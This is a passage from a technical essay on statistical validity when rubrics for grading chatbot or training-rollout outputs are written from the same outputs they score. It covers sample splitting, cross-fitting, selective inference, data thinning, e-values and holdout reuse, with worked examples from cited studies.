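| 1 | Candidate's morals | Taxes |
| 2 | Candidate's morals | Taxes |
| 3 | Polarization | Immigration |
| 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

If persons 1 and 2 receive the treatment, the four texts mention only morals and immigration, and a sensible researcher would create those two categories. If persons 3 and 4 receive it, the texts mention only taxes and polarization. If persons 1 and 3 receive it, all four topics appear. The researcher would measure different outcomes in each case, although the people and their opinions are the same.

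This can also bias the result. The treatment would make two of the four people write about morals, so its true effect on that topic is 50 percentage points. Of the six ways to choose two people for treatment, one gives a measured effect of 100 points, four give 50 and one gives zero, which averages to the correct 50. But in the case that gives zero, nobody mentions morals, so the researcher never creates the category and doesn't report an estimate for it. The estimates from the other five cases average 60 points.

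Experimenters normally assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which treatment another person receives. In this example, the four people never influence each other, but the researcher links their results by building one codebook from all of their texts. The chatbot team linked its results in the same way. One of B's answers could lose a point for lacking examples only because enough of A's other answers contained them for someone to write that criterion.

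The other problem is overfitting. Researchers try several codebooks and keep one that gives clear and interesting results, which may be partly due to chance. Egami and colleagues consider the risk especially high with texts because there are so many ways to code them, and because people can easily justify a pattern once they have seen it. Rereading the texts to check the categories may therefore not expose a chance pattern.

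Writing the codebook before reading anything would solve both problems, but Egami and colleagues warn that researchers would miss important concepts and measure others badly. They prefer to split the texts.

### The procedure

Egami and colleagues call the texts used to develop the codebook the training set, and the rest the test set. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the texts at random before doing anything else with them, including preliminary cleaning. Half and half is a reasonable default.
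2. Develop the codebook on the training set, revising it as often as is useful.
3. Check that the name of each category matches the texts in it. Then fix the names, some example texts and the plan for the analysis.
4. Apply the codebook to the test set once and estimate the effect.
5. Read texts in the test set to see whether the categories still fit, without changing anything.

A survey company or another third party can hold the test set, which makes it easier for others to believe that nobody looked.

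The researchers used this procedure to study attitudes to punishment. People read about a 28-year-old man convicted of entering the United States illegally. In one version he had never been in prison, and in the other he had served two prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and had been deported. Participants said whether he should go to prison and explained why. A statistical program then grouped the explanations into topics based on their words.

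The first analysis used an older telephone survey. For the second, the team recruited 1,000 people online, used half of the responses as a training set to find topics, and named the topics using three categories it had already chosen: prison, deportation and being allowed to stay. When the team looked at the other half, the test set, it realised that some of the names were wrong. Changing them would have defeated the purpose of the split, so the team recruited another 1,000 people. This time two researchers named the topics separately, using only the training set, and agreed on a final list before looking at the test set.

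In the final test set, people who read about the criminal record wrote more about maximum punishment, deportation and sending the man back. Those who read the other version were more likely to write that he should be able to stay or that the punishment should depend on the circumstances. All three experiments gave broadly similar results even though each had its own codebook, which is good evidence that the effect didn't come from one lucky set of categories.

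### What has to be independent

In the notation used earlier for the chatbot team, *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)) is a test whose rubric *φ* depends on the same data *y* that it scores. Splitting the data into *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> changes this to

*T*(*y*<sub>2</sub>; *φ*(*y*<sub>1</sub>))

If the two parts are independent, the team learns nothing from *y*<sub>1</sub> about the chance features of *y*<sub>2</sub>. It can treat the rubric as if it had been chosen before *y*<sub>2</sub> was collected, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid. Neufeld and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the selection can be informal and improvised. The team doesn't need to record how reading answers led it to the criterion "gives examples", or list the other criteria it might have written.

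Outputs that could share a chance feature have to go in the same half of the sample. If both chatbots answered the same 50 questions, the team should split by question and keep both answers to a question together. Otherwise someone could read A's answer to an unusual question, write a criterion suited to it, and then score B's answer to the same question with it. Near-duplicate questions and messages from the same conversation should also stay together.

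The scoring sample also determines how widely the result applies. Suppose customers ask about delivery and refunds equally often. A gives examples in every answer about delivery and in no answer about refunds, while B does the opposite, so neither chatbot gives more examples overall. If 30 of the team's 50 questions happen to be about delivery, A will lead by 20 points. It will have the same lead if both chatbots answer those 50 questions again, but the expected gap on new customer questions is zero.

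A claim about what customers ask in general needs new questions, because new answers to the same questions support a claim only about those questions. The difference can be large. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on tuning prompts, had a model answer 1,001 multiple-choice law questions ten times under each of five prompts, with random sampling turned on. The model got the question right in some attempts and wrong in others for only 11.6 percent of the question-and-prompt pairs. New answers to those questions would therefore repeat most of the luck of which questions were in the test. Long written answers probably vary more between attempts.

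Setting some prompts aside doesn't help when a rubric applies to only one prompt, because criteria about storing insulin can't score an answer about testing for carbon dioxide. Neufeld and colleagues point out a similar limit. If someone picks the best of several candidates using the only measurement of each, no data is left to estimate the winner's value. A team with a prompt-specific rubric therefore needs at least two batches of outputs for the same prompt, one to read and one to score. It can get the second batch by running the chatbots again, which is much easier than recruiting another 1,000 people.

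The average gap across many such rubrics can also estimate the gap for new prompts if the team draws its original prompts at random, uses separate outputs to write and score each rubric, and would write rubrics for the new prompts in the same way.

Splitting the sample removes only the errors that come from chance features of the outputs the team read. It doesn't correct coverage bias, a biased judge, or a criterion such as "uses bullet points" that rewards one chatbot's habits.

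### Less data for each task

The most obvious drawback is that each half contains less information. The table shows what the chatbot team loses by splitting each chatbot's 50 answers in half. The first two rows assume a criterion that about half of all answers meet.

| | All 50 answers from each | 25 answers from each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 10 points | 14 points |
| Chance of detecting a real 20-point gap | 52% | 29% |
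| Chance of seeing a fault that affects one of A's answers in 20 | 92% | 72% |

The first column describes two separate ideals, because the team can't read all 50 answers to choose criteria and also score them validly in the ordinary way. But a team that splits the sample will miss some faults while reading and some real differences while scoring. It also discards any information in the first half about the size of the gap, beyond what it needed to choose the criteria. Some statistical corrections recover part of that information.

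The best place to split depends on which task needs more data. Egami and colleagues analysed 113,424 complaints to a US consumer protection agency and used only 10 percent, about 11,000 texts, to find features that might affect how quickly companies responded. They used the other 90 percent to estimate the effects of those features. The same split of 100 answers would give a team only ten to read when choosing criteria. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that the right proportions are hard to judge, because researchers must choose them before they know what they will be measuring.

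A chatbot team can usually avoid the dilemma by generating more answers, but reading and grading them may be the expensive part, especially if the judges are doctors or lawyers.

### A test set works once

Egami and colleagues had to run their third experiment because a test set no longer provides an independent test once researchers have looked at it. If the chatbot team scores its held-out answers, notices that some "examples" are irrelevant and tightens the criterion, those answers become part of the selection sample, and a new score on them would again be circular.

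Splitting is awkward for teams that revise their rubrics over many rounds, because a valid score after each of five rounds requires five fresh batches. A team needs fewer fresh answers if it does all five rounds on the answers it has already read, accepts that the scores along the way are unreliable, and uses the scoring sample only at the end.

If the final check reveals a bad criterion, the team can report the score from the old rubric and say what was wrong with the criterion. The team needs new answers to report a score from the corrected rubric.

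### Repeated splits

The result of a single split also depends partly on chance, because another random split of the same answers might lead the team to choose different criteria and report a different gap. The team could be tempted to try several splits and report the most flattering one, so it should choose the split in advance.

Averaging over many divisions reduces this luck. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN for a parallel case, in which a developer tries many prompts on benchmark questions and wants to report how well the tuned system performs. It works as follows:

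1. A tuning program uses one set of questions to produce a shortlist of prompts. The shortlist then stays fixed.
2. SIREN randomly divides a separate pool of questions in half.
3. It calculates each prompt's accuracy on the first half and gives more weight to prompts that did better.
4. It takes the weighted average of the prompts' accuracies on the second half.
5. It repeats this for ten random divisions and averages the results.

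If *s*<sub>k</sub> is the accuracy of prompt *k* on the first half, its weight is

*w*<sub>k</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>l</sub> exp(*s*<sub>l</sub>/*τ*)

A small value of *τ* puts nearly all the weight on the best prompt, and a large value spreads it evenly.

The ten results aren't independent, because the same questions appear in many of the divisions. Treating them as ten separate experiments would give a misleading margin of error. SIREN instead estimates how much each question affected the final average, both by changing the weights and by contributing to the held-out scores. It then calculates the margin of error from the variation between questions.

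Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used a tuning program that searched for prompts at random, and ran it on 11 models with four tuning budgets, for 44 cases. The table compares four ways of reporting the result. The last column counts the cases in which a method agreed with the researchers' reference value on whether the tuned system beat the default prompt.

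| Reporting method | Average difference from the reference | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt's score on all the questions | +3.06 points | 21 of 44 |
| One split, best prompt | +1.48 points | 35 of 44 |
| Ten splits, best prompt each time | +2.25 points | 29 of 44 |
| SIREN | −0.01 points | 42 of 44 |

SIREN's advantage is much less impressive than it looks. The reference value averages the results of SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 divisions of the same questions instead of ten, so SIREN was almost certain to come close to it.

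The methods also estimate partly different quantities. Zhang and colleagues set *τ* to 1 and measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. For example, two prompts with accuracies of 30 and 40 percent get weights of 47.5 and 52.5 percent. The reference is therefore close to the average score of the whole shortlist, but a developer who plans to use only the best prompt would want to know that prompt's score.

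The method in the table's third row picks the best prompt on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half, so the score doesn't include the luck that helped the prompt win. The average score is still 2.25 points above the reference. About three-quarters of the 3.06-point difference therefore seems to come from comparing the best prompt with a mixture of prompts. The remaining 0.8 points is a rough estimate of the winner's curse. It may be slightly too high, since choosing with half the questions sometimes picks a worse prompt. The same subtraction gives 0.7 to 0.9 points in Zhang and colleagues' three other combinations of subject and tuning program.

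Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with a reference value for the quantity it was meant to estimate. Over 176 cases in mathematics and law, reporting the best score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and each got the direction right in 165 cases. But this check drew its "new" questions from those the models had already answered, so it can't measure how much a winning prompt benefited from the particular questions in the pool.

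A simulation gives clearer evidence that SIREN corrects for luck. Zhang and colleagues created 50 equally good candidates, so that the highest-scoring one and a mixture of them had the same true accuracy, and tested them on 500 questions. The highest-scoring candidate's score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value only 49 percent of the time. Intervals based on SIREN contained it about 94 percent of the time.

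Repeating the split also made the results more stable. In the 176-case comparison, picking the best prompt from a single split gave an average error of 1.28 points, and averaging over ten splits reduced it to 0.56.

A rubric team could use repeated splits to choose from a fixed list of criteria, provided it wrote the list without reading the outputs in the pool. Repeated splits wouldn't work for criteria that people write while reading, because someone who has read all 100 answers can't forget half of them before the next split. They are more practical when a language model writes the criteria, because it can start each time with no memory of the earlier halves.

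### Testing criteria on held-out rollouts

Training pipelines can also set outputs aside. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing*. Their method, RoRo, trains a program called a router to divide work between two language models. The small model drafts each step of a solution, and the router either accepts the step or has the larger model redo it. Training rewards the router for correct answers, low cost and sensible decisions along the way.

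A rubric measures how sensible those decisions were. For each problem, a language model called the Rubricor reads the group of rollouts and writes criteria, which another model, the Judge, uses to score the same rollouts. First, though, each criterion has to pass three tests on about 1,200 other rollouts, taken from 200 problems that Ye and colleagues set aside:

- **It must predict which rollouts are better.** The criterion's scores must have a statistically significant correlation with preference labels, after allowing for cost and whether the answer was correct.
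- **It must separate rollouts.** The standard deviation of its scores must be more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **It must not simply reveal the answer.** A criterion fails if its scores carry too much information about whether the final answer was correct.

A rubric with five criteria has five chances for one to pass the first test by luck, so RoRo applies a Holm-Bonferroni correction. It orders the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/5, or 0.01. The next must be below 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on. At the first failure, the procedure stops and drops that criterion and all those after it. This keeps the chance that at least one worthless criterion passes at 5 percent or less. If fewer than two criteria pass all three tests, RoRo discards the rubric and leaves that group of rollouts out of the training step.

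The filter seems to help a little. Without it, average accuracy fell from 79.3 to 78.5 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and from 59.9 to 58.1 percent on the harder OmniMath. The drops were the same size when Ye and colleagues used a different large model.

A weak relationship can pass the test. With 1,200 independent rollouts, a correlation of about 0.07 would meet the strictest of the five thresholds. The correction applies only within each rubric, so if the Rubricor wrote 1,000 rubrics full of worthless criteria, as many as 50 could contain one that passed. RoRo uses the same 1,200 rollouts throughout training, so a criterion that matches a chance pattern in them will pass every time.

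The preference labels have another weakness. After the test controls for cost and correctness, most of what remains comes from pairs that Ye and colleagues labelled using three criteria of their own. The filter may therefore mainly favour criteria that agree with those three.

RoRo's criteria can be checked on other problems because they are about when to call the larger model, which applies to any problem. A criterion that requires a warning about one particular drug interaction wouldn't apply to most medical conversations, so a filter like this would reject it.

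RoRo's filter also doesn't separate the selection sample from the scoring sample, because the Rubricor still reads the rollouts it will help score. The filter can show that a criterion is useful in general, but chance features of the current rollouts can still determine which useful criteria the Rubricor writes.

### A cross-fitted reward

A stricter design would never score a rollout with criteria that came from it. Statisticians call it cross-fitting when each part of the data is scored using choices made on another part. The version below is a derivation and has not been tested.

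The policy writes eight rollouts to a prompt, as in the pipelines described earlier. The training program then does the following:

1. A language model reads rollouts 1 to 4 and writes rubric *C*<sub>1</sub>.
2. In a separate call, with no access to the first rubric, it reads rollouts 5 to 8 and writes rubric *C*<sub>2</sub>.
3. The judge scores rollouts 5 to 8 with *C*<sub>1</sub> and rollouts 1 to 4 with *C*<sub>2</sub>.
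4. The program calculates each rollout's advantage in the usual way, but with the mean and standard deviation of only the four rewards in its half.

The policy samples the eight rollouts independently, so *C*<sub>1</sub> contains no information about the chance features of rollouts 5 to 8. If rollout 6 happens to have headings, that can't be why *C*<sub>1</sub> rewards headings. Before the judge scores them, rollouts 5 to 8 all have the same expected reward under *C*<sub>1</sub>.

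Rollouts have to be compared within their own half because one half's rubric may be harder than the other's. For example, rollouts 1 to 4 might score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, while rollouts 5 to 8 score 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 on an easier rubric. If the program compared all eight, rollout 3 would get an advantage of −0.30 although it was the best in its half, and rollout 8 would get +0.30 although it was the worst in its half. When the program compares them within their halves, rollout 3 gets +1.41 and rollout 8 gets −1.41.

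Cross-fitting could also make a spread filter, which keeps only criteria that separate the rollouts, much better at removing judge errors. In the earlier example, where a judge wrongly failed 5 percent of rollouts, a criterion that all eight rollouts met falsely appeared to separate them in 34 percent of groups.

In the cross-fitted version, the criterion has to separate the rollouts in the half it came from before the judge applies it to the other half, so a false difference requires an error in both halves. The chance of at least one error among four rollouts is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 18.5 percent, so the chance of errors in both halves is 3.4 percent. This assumes that the model proposes the criterion from both halves and that errors are independent. The benefit would be smaller if some prompts were harder to judge than others, because errors in the two halves would then tend to occur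 together.

The biggest drawback is that the design can't reliably reward a feature that only one rollout has. Suppose only rollout 2 includes an important safety warning. The model adds the warning to *C*<sub>1</sub>, but *C*<sub>1</sub> scores only rollouts 5 to 8, and none of them has it. Rollout 2 is scored with *C*<sub>2</sub>, which came from rollouts without a warning and may not mention one, so the best response may get no credit for its warning. If two of the eight rollouts have the warning, they fall into different halves only 57 percent of the time.

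Finding such features is one of the main reasons to read rollouts during training. A pipeline could save the criterion and apply it the next time the prompt comes up, as EvoRubric does with its memory, but the policy might not produce the warning again for a long time.

The smaller groups have other drawbacks. A fault that affects one rollout in five has an 83 percent chance of appearing among eight rollouts but only 59 percent among four, so the model is likely to see fewer kinds of fault when it writes criteria. If each rollout has an even chance of meeting a criterion, all four rollouts in a half get the same verdict 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for a group of eight. The mean and standard deviation are also less reliable with only four rewards. The number of verdicts stays the same if the rubrics are the same length, but the pipeline needs two calls to write criteria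 instead of one.

Sampling 16 rollouts and splitting them into two groups of eight would restore the original group size but double the work of generating and judging responses. Writing criteria from seven rollouts to score the eighth would use the data more fully, but each rollout would have its own rubric, so the scores would not be fairly comparable.

Cross-fitting also leaves any error that both halves share, such as a judge's bias towards confident answers.

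## Can the same outputs be used twice with a correction?

Sometimes a team can't set any outputs aside. It may have read them all before anyone thought about circularity, or the company may have withdrawn one of the chatbots. Statisticians have methods, called selective inference, for choosing a question and answering it with the same data. Most of these methods require an exact description of how the team made its choice, or at least a list of what it could have chosen. A team that wrote its rubric while reading the outputs usually can't provide either.

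### Correcting for 20 known candidates

Suppose a team starts with a fixed list of 20 independent criteria. It grades 50 answers from each chatbot on all 20 and reports the criterion that most favours A. The gap on that criterion is 30 points, or 3.0 standard errors. If the team had chosen the criterion in advance, a test of whether the real gap is above zero would give a p-value of 0.0013.

Simultaneous inference accounts for every criterion the team could have chosen. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates, here 20, which gives 0.027. The chance that at least one of the 20 gaps reaches 3.0 standard errors by luck can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the correction is valid however the team picked its criterion. It is also valid when criteria overlap, but stricter than necessary.

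*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes how particle physicists correct for the same problem. The ATLAS experiment's evidence for the Higgs boson was 5.9 standard deviations at the mass where it was strongest, and still 5.1 after a correction for all the other masses searched.

In 2013, Berk and colleagues extended simultaneous inference to regression, where an analyst may keep any subset of the variables. With 10 variables there are 1,023 possible subsets, and the method's confidence intervals allow for all of them. The analyst can therefore choose a subset in any way, even informally, but the intervals are wider as a result.

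Conditional inference compares the winner only with other batches in which the same criterion would have won. If the runner-up's gap is *l* standard errors, the team would have tested this criterion only if its own gap was above *l*. For a winner at *x* standard errors, the p-value becomes

*p* = (1 − Φ(*x*)) / (1 − Φ(*l*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies both corrections to the 30-point gap. The intervals are two-sided.

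| Method | p-value | 90% confidence interval for the real gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0013 | 14 to 46 points |
| Bonferroni | 0.027 | 2 to 58 points |
| Conditional, runner-up at 14 points | 0.017 | 8 to 46 points |
| Conditional, runner-up at 28 points | 0.53 | −120 to 40 points |

A runner-up at 14 points is typical when the chatbots are identical, and the conditional test then gives stronger evidence than Bonferroni. When the runner-up is at 28 points, the evidence disappears. The interval then includes impossible gaps below −100 points, because the formula treats the gap as a normal variable with no limits. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that conditional intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average.

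The last row is hard to accept because two strong criteria should be better evidence than one. If none of the 20 criteria had a real gap, two or more would reach 28 points only about 0.1 percent of the time. This doesn't affect the conditional test, which treats the runner-up's result as fixed. The Holm-Bonferroni procedure, which RoRo uses to filter its criteria, would accept both criteria at the 5 percent level.

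Lee and colleagues showed in 2016 how to make a conditional correction for the lasso, a widely used method that drops weak variables from a regression. If the data follow a normal distribution, the conditional distribution can be calculated exactly, because a set of linear inequalities describes every dataset in which the lasso would keep the same variables.

Fithian, Sun and Taylor developed the general theory, including a method called data carving. In carving, the analyst makes the choice using part of the data, then tests it on all the data, conditioning only on the choice. This recovers information that sample splitting discards, and Neufeld and colleagues report that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting. But each selection rule needs its own calculation, and there is little ready-made software.

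### Which guarantee to want

Neufeld and colleagues show how the two guarantees differ in the simulation where one candidate has a true value of 4 standard errors and the others have zero. The table shows how often a 90 percent interval contained the winner's true value. A conditional interval achieves the rates in the last column by construction.

| Datasets counted | No correction | Bonferroni | Conditional |
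|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 98.3% | 90% |
| The best candidate won | 93.6% | 100% | 90% |
| Another candidate won by luck | 0% | 81.1% | 90% |

Bonferroni intervals contain the true value more often than their stated rate overall, but less often when the winner came out on top by luck. Neufeld and colleagues think overconfidence is especially bad in that case. In their example, a government tests several programmes and adopts the one with the best results. If it adopts the wrong programme, a Bonferroni interval is also more likely to be wrong about how well that programme works. They therefore prefer the conditional guarantee, but accept that others may disagree and that this guarantee can leave almost no power to detect an effect.

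Goeman and Solari (2022) argue in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* that the choice of what to test and the test itself should be judged as a single procedure. A conditional method, which limits false findings to 5 percent for each possible choice, also limits them to 5 percent on average over all choices. An unconditional method has to meet only the average limit, so it can use information that conditioning discards. For every conditional method there is therefore an unconditional one that makes all the same findings and possibly more.

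They illustrate this with a rule that discards hypotheses whose p-values are above a cut-off. Suppose the chatbot team drops every criterion with a p-value above 0.5. A conditional correction then doubles the remaining p-values. If ten of the 20 criteria remain, a Bonferroni correction multiplies their p-values by a further ten, so the total factor is 20, the same as if the team had dropped nothing. If only three remain, the total factor is six, so dropping criteria has helped. Goeman and Solari would count the whole procedure as one test of all 20 criteria and look for ways to improve it.

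They call their main observation "completely trivial" as mathematics, and it doesn't show which method is better in a particular case. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) cites experiments in which existing unconditional methods seemed less powerful than conditional ones. Those results can be consistent with the observation, because the best possible unconditional method may not be one that anybody uses.

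In the 20-criteria example, which test is better depends on the gaps on the other criteria. If A's true lead is 30 points on one criterion and zero on the other 19, Bonferroni detects the lead 58 percent of the time at the 5 percent level, and the conditional test about 52 percent. If B's true lead is 30 points on each of the other 19, the runner-up criterion is usually far behind the winning one, and the conditional test detects A's lead about 90 percent of the time, while Bonferroni's rate stays at 58 percent.

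### Adding noise instead of splitting

Data thinning divides a measurement into two independent parts, even when there is only one measurement. Suppose a leaderboard publishes the gap *Y* between two chatbots on each criterion, with its standard error *s*, but not the individual verdicts. The team can't split the answers. It can draw a random number *ζ* from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *ε*(1 − *ε*)*s*², and calculate

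*Y*<sub>sel</sub> = *εY* + *ζ*

*Y*<sub>inf</sub> = (1 − *ε*)*Y* − *ζ*

The team uses *Y*<sub>sel</sub> to choose a criterion and *Y*<sub>inf</sub> to estimate its gap. The noise in *Y* pushes both parts in the same direction, while *ζ* pushes them in opposite directions. With this variance the two effects cancel, so the parts are uncorrelated, and if *Y* is normal they are independent.

For a gap of 30 points with a standard error of 10, setting *ε* to one half gives *ζ* a standard deviation of 5 points. If the team draws +4 for *ζ*, the two parts are 19 and 11. Doubling them gives two estimates of the gap, 38 and 22 points, each with a standard error of 14 points. Splitting 50 answers in half would have given the same standard error, so thinning is no more precise here, but it also works in cases where splitting doesn't.

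The parts are independent only if the team knows the standard error. If the true standard error is 12 points and the team uses 10, the parts have a correlation of 0.18. For identical chatbots and 20 independent criteria, choosing a criterion with one part would then again produce a false gap of about 5 points in the other. If the criteria overlap, the added noise must also have the same correlations as the criteria.

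A team cannot thin a single yes-or-no verdict into independent parts. It can thin a count, such as 27 passes out of 50, but this is equivalent to randomly splitting the 50 verdicts into two groups, which is sample splitting. A related method, data fission, can handle yes-or-no data by allowing the parts to depend on each other, but the analysis is much harder.

Neufeld and colleagues tested these methods on gene activity in blood cells, where researchers often group cells by their activity and then test whether the groups differ. In one dataset, all the cells were supposed to be the same type, so there should have been no real differences to find. Thinning gave p-values that were closer to correct than those from an uncorrected test but still too small, probably because the data didn't follow the assumed distribution. In a second dataset with two real cell types, the uncorrected test found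 differences in 800 of 1,000 genes, and the corrected methods found between 644 and 714.

Two newer methods need weaker assumptions. In *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning*, Perry, Panigrahi and Witten (2026) add noise to a quantity that behaves like an average over many observations, and so is approximately normal even when individual observations are not. A team could use this method if it had a fixed list of criteria and ran a lasso to find which ones predict human ratings.

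In *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization*, Dharamshi, Zou and Witten (2026) create one copy of the data with noise added and another with the same noise subtracted. The analyst chooses a hypothesis using the first copy, then predicts the second copy from the first, assuming the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the prediction errors will be unrelated to the first copy, so the analyst tests whether they are. The analyst doesn't need to know the data's distribution or state a selection rule in advance. But the observations must be independent, and the test is accurate only for large samples and has almost no power if too little noise is added.

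All of these methods hide part of the data from whoever chooses the criteria. That is easy when a program chooses them from pass rates. But a person who reads an answer has seen all of it, and adding noise to the pass rates afterwards doesn't change that.

### E-values and a test with a language-model judge

*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents a method that lets a developer choose promising versions of a system in any way, then evaluate them with the same data. The method estimates the whole distribution of each version's scores, so the developer can see how often a version does badly as well as its average. For each chosen version, it draws a band that should contain the true distribution. It guarantees that, on average, no more than a set share of these bands, such as 10 percent, fail to contain the true distribution.

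The method uses e-values. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when a hypothesis is true, so it reaches 100 by chance at most 1 percent of the time. Suppose the developer has *K* candidates, chooses *M* of them, and wants a miss rate of at most *δ*:

1. For any distribution a candidate might have, the method calculates a p-value from the largest difference between that distribution and the observed one.
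2. It converts the p-value into an e-value, for example with the formula 1/(2√*p*).
3. The candidate's band contains every distribution whose e-value is below *K*/(*δM*).

A band misses only if the true distribution's e-value reaches *K*/(*δM*), so a miss, counted as 1, is at most *δM*/*K* times that e-value. Averaging over the *M* chosen candidates cancels *M*, so the share of misses is at most *δ*/*K* times the sum of all *K* e-values. The expected share is therefore at most *δ*, however the developer chose the *M* candidates.

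Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on BIRD, a benchmark in which language models turn questions into database queries. They chose five of ten ways of generating the queries and aimed for a miss rate of 10 percent. The miss rate was 37.2 percent when they reused the data without a correction and 8.7 percent with their method. Selection did much less harm in a simulation where they kept the best 1,000 of 2,000 similar models. Uncorrected bands missed between 8 and 11 percent of the time, and the correction made the bands almost 50 percent wider.

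Farzaneh and Simeone also ran a test in which a small language model, Zephyr-7B, compared each query with a correct one and scored it from 0 to 10. They chose two of five ways of generating queries, using 100 examples. Their bands missed only 0.3 percent of the time. They could guarantee that the better of the two ways would score at least 4.92 on 75 percent of questions. With sample splitting, they could guarantee only 0.93.

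But this comparison favours their method of reusing the data. They gave sample splitting only 31 of the 100 examples for evaluation, a number they had calculated to make the splitting bands wider. Those bands extended 0.220 on either side of the observed distribution, compared with 0.183 for reuse. By their formula, an even split would have given 0.173. With two of five candidates chosen, reuse gives narrower bands only when splitting would leave less than 45 percent of the data for evaluation.

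The judge's scores also correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with a measure that included running the queries and checking the results. The guarantee is about the scores Zephyr-7B will give, so it can't make up for a weak judge.

A rubric team could use this method if it had written 20 rubrics in advance and wanted to keep the most useful five. It would need the full number, 20, to calculate the bands.

### Why free-text rubrics are hard to correct for

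A Bonferroni correction requires the number of candidate criteria, but when someone reads 100 answers and writes "gives examples", there is no list of candidates to count. Goeman and Solari discuss an analyst who chooses hypotheses freely after looking at half the data. The full set of candidates is then unknown, except that it includes the hypotheses the analyst chose.

Physicists have a milder version of this problem. Grosso and colleagues point out that the number of places where a particle could have appeared depends on whether one counts a single analysis, a research programme or a whole laboratory. They recommend that physicists always state which definition they used. A rubric team would have to decide whether to count "includes a sample calculation" as a separate candidate from "gives examples".

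Conditional inference can work without a list, but it requires identifying the batches of answers that would have led to the same choice. If the choice was the best of 20 criteria, these are the batches in which that criterion's number is larger than the other 19. No such description exists when a model read the outputs and wrote the criterion. Neufeld and colleagues say the method is unlikely to suit choices made through informal, unrecorded exploration. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) notes that complicated selection algorithms have held back conditional inference even in ordinary statistics, and that researchers have turned to approximations and simulation.

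Unlike a person, a language model assigns a probability to any text, so a team could calculate how likely the model was to write this exact rubric after reading these answers. But to correct the score, the team would also need that probability for every other batch of answers the chatbots might have given. Simulation would hardly help, since the model would almost never write the same rubric word for word from another batch.

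Rerunning the whole process avoids this difficulty. Grosso and colleagues describe permutation tests, in which an analyst shuffles the labels on two samples and repeats the entire analysis, including any search. The chatbot team could swap the labels A and B at random within each question, ask the same model to write a new rubric from the shuffled answers, and score those answers with it. If the chatbots are identical, the real labels are no more likely than shuffled ones to produce a large gap in scores. Suppose the team does this 199 times and nine of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Counting the real gap too, the p-value is 10/200, or 0.05.

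With five criteria per rubric, 100 answers and 199 shuffles, the judge would have to give about 100,000 verdicts. The test also doesn't correct the estimate of the gap. Suppose A really is friendlier, and the model's rubric has one criterion about friendliness and four about chance differences. The test may correctly reject the hypothesis that A and B are identical, but the reported gap will still be too large. As with repeated splits, the method doesn't work when people write the criteria.

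### Counting the rubrics someone could have written

A team can put a limit on the error without listing candidate rubrics by counting how many rubrics of a given length could exist. If a code fixed in advance can express the rubric in 100 bits (zeros or ones), there are at most 2<sup>100</sup> rubrics of that length.

For any single rubric chosen in advance, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far one chatbot's average score in the sample can be from its long-run average. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the team has *n* independent outputs, the chance of an error larger than *ε* is at most 2 exp(−2*nε*²). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, includes a theorem that extends such limits to choices based on the data. If each possible choice has at most a probability *β* of giving a bad result, and there are *N* possible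 choices, the chance of a bad result for the one actually chosen is at most *Nβ*. With *b* bits and a 5 percent chance of failure, the error is therefore at most

*ε* = √((*b* ln 2 + ln 40) / 2*n*)

The table gives this bound in percentage points.

| What the team could have chosen | Bits | 500 outputs | 5,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric fixed in advance | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Any five criteria from a list of 20 | 14 | 12 | 4 |
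| Any rubric of 100 bits | 100 | 27 | 8.5 |
| Any rubric of 400 bits | 400 | 53 | 17 |

The bound covers every rubric the code can express, so the team can revise its rubric any number of times and only the length of the final version counts. The code has to include weights and thresholds as well as wording, and the judge must grade each output separately. The bound is √2 times as large for a gap between two chatbots with separate sets of independent answers. A 100-bit rubric and 500 answers from each chatbot would leave an uncertainty of 38 points, which is too large to tell similar chatbots apart.

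A language model can serve as the code if the team picks it before anyone sees the outputs and gives it only the task description. A rubric's code length in bits is then the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability under that model, so a rubric with a probability of one in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits. Wording that the model would probably have produced anyway adds few bits, while wording that depends on something surprising in the outputs adds more. If words averaged 3 bits each, 100 bits would allow 33 words, or about five short criteria.

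The bound would be about right for a team that searched 2<sup>100</sup> independent rubrics for the best score. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the ceiling on the expected maximum is 26 points. No team searches that many rubrics, and most rubrics overlap, so the real error is probably far smaller, but the bound can't be used to estimate how much smaller.

### Reusing a held-out set

Limiting what a team learns from held-out outputs gives much tighter bounds than limiting the length of its rubric. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in their reusable holdout. An analyst explores one set of data freely, while a program keeps a second set hidden. To check a result, the analyst has the program calculate it on both sets. If the two values are close, the program returns the one from the first set, which reveals very little about the second. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns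 the hidden set's value with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget.

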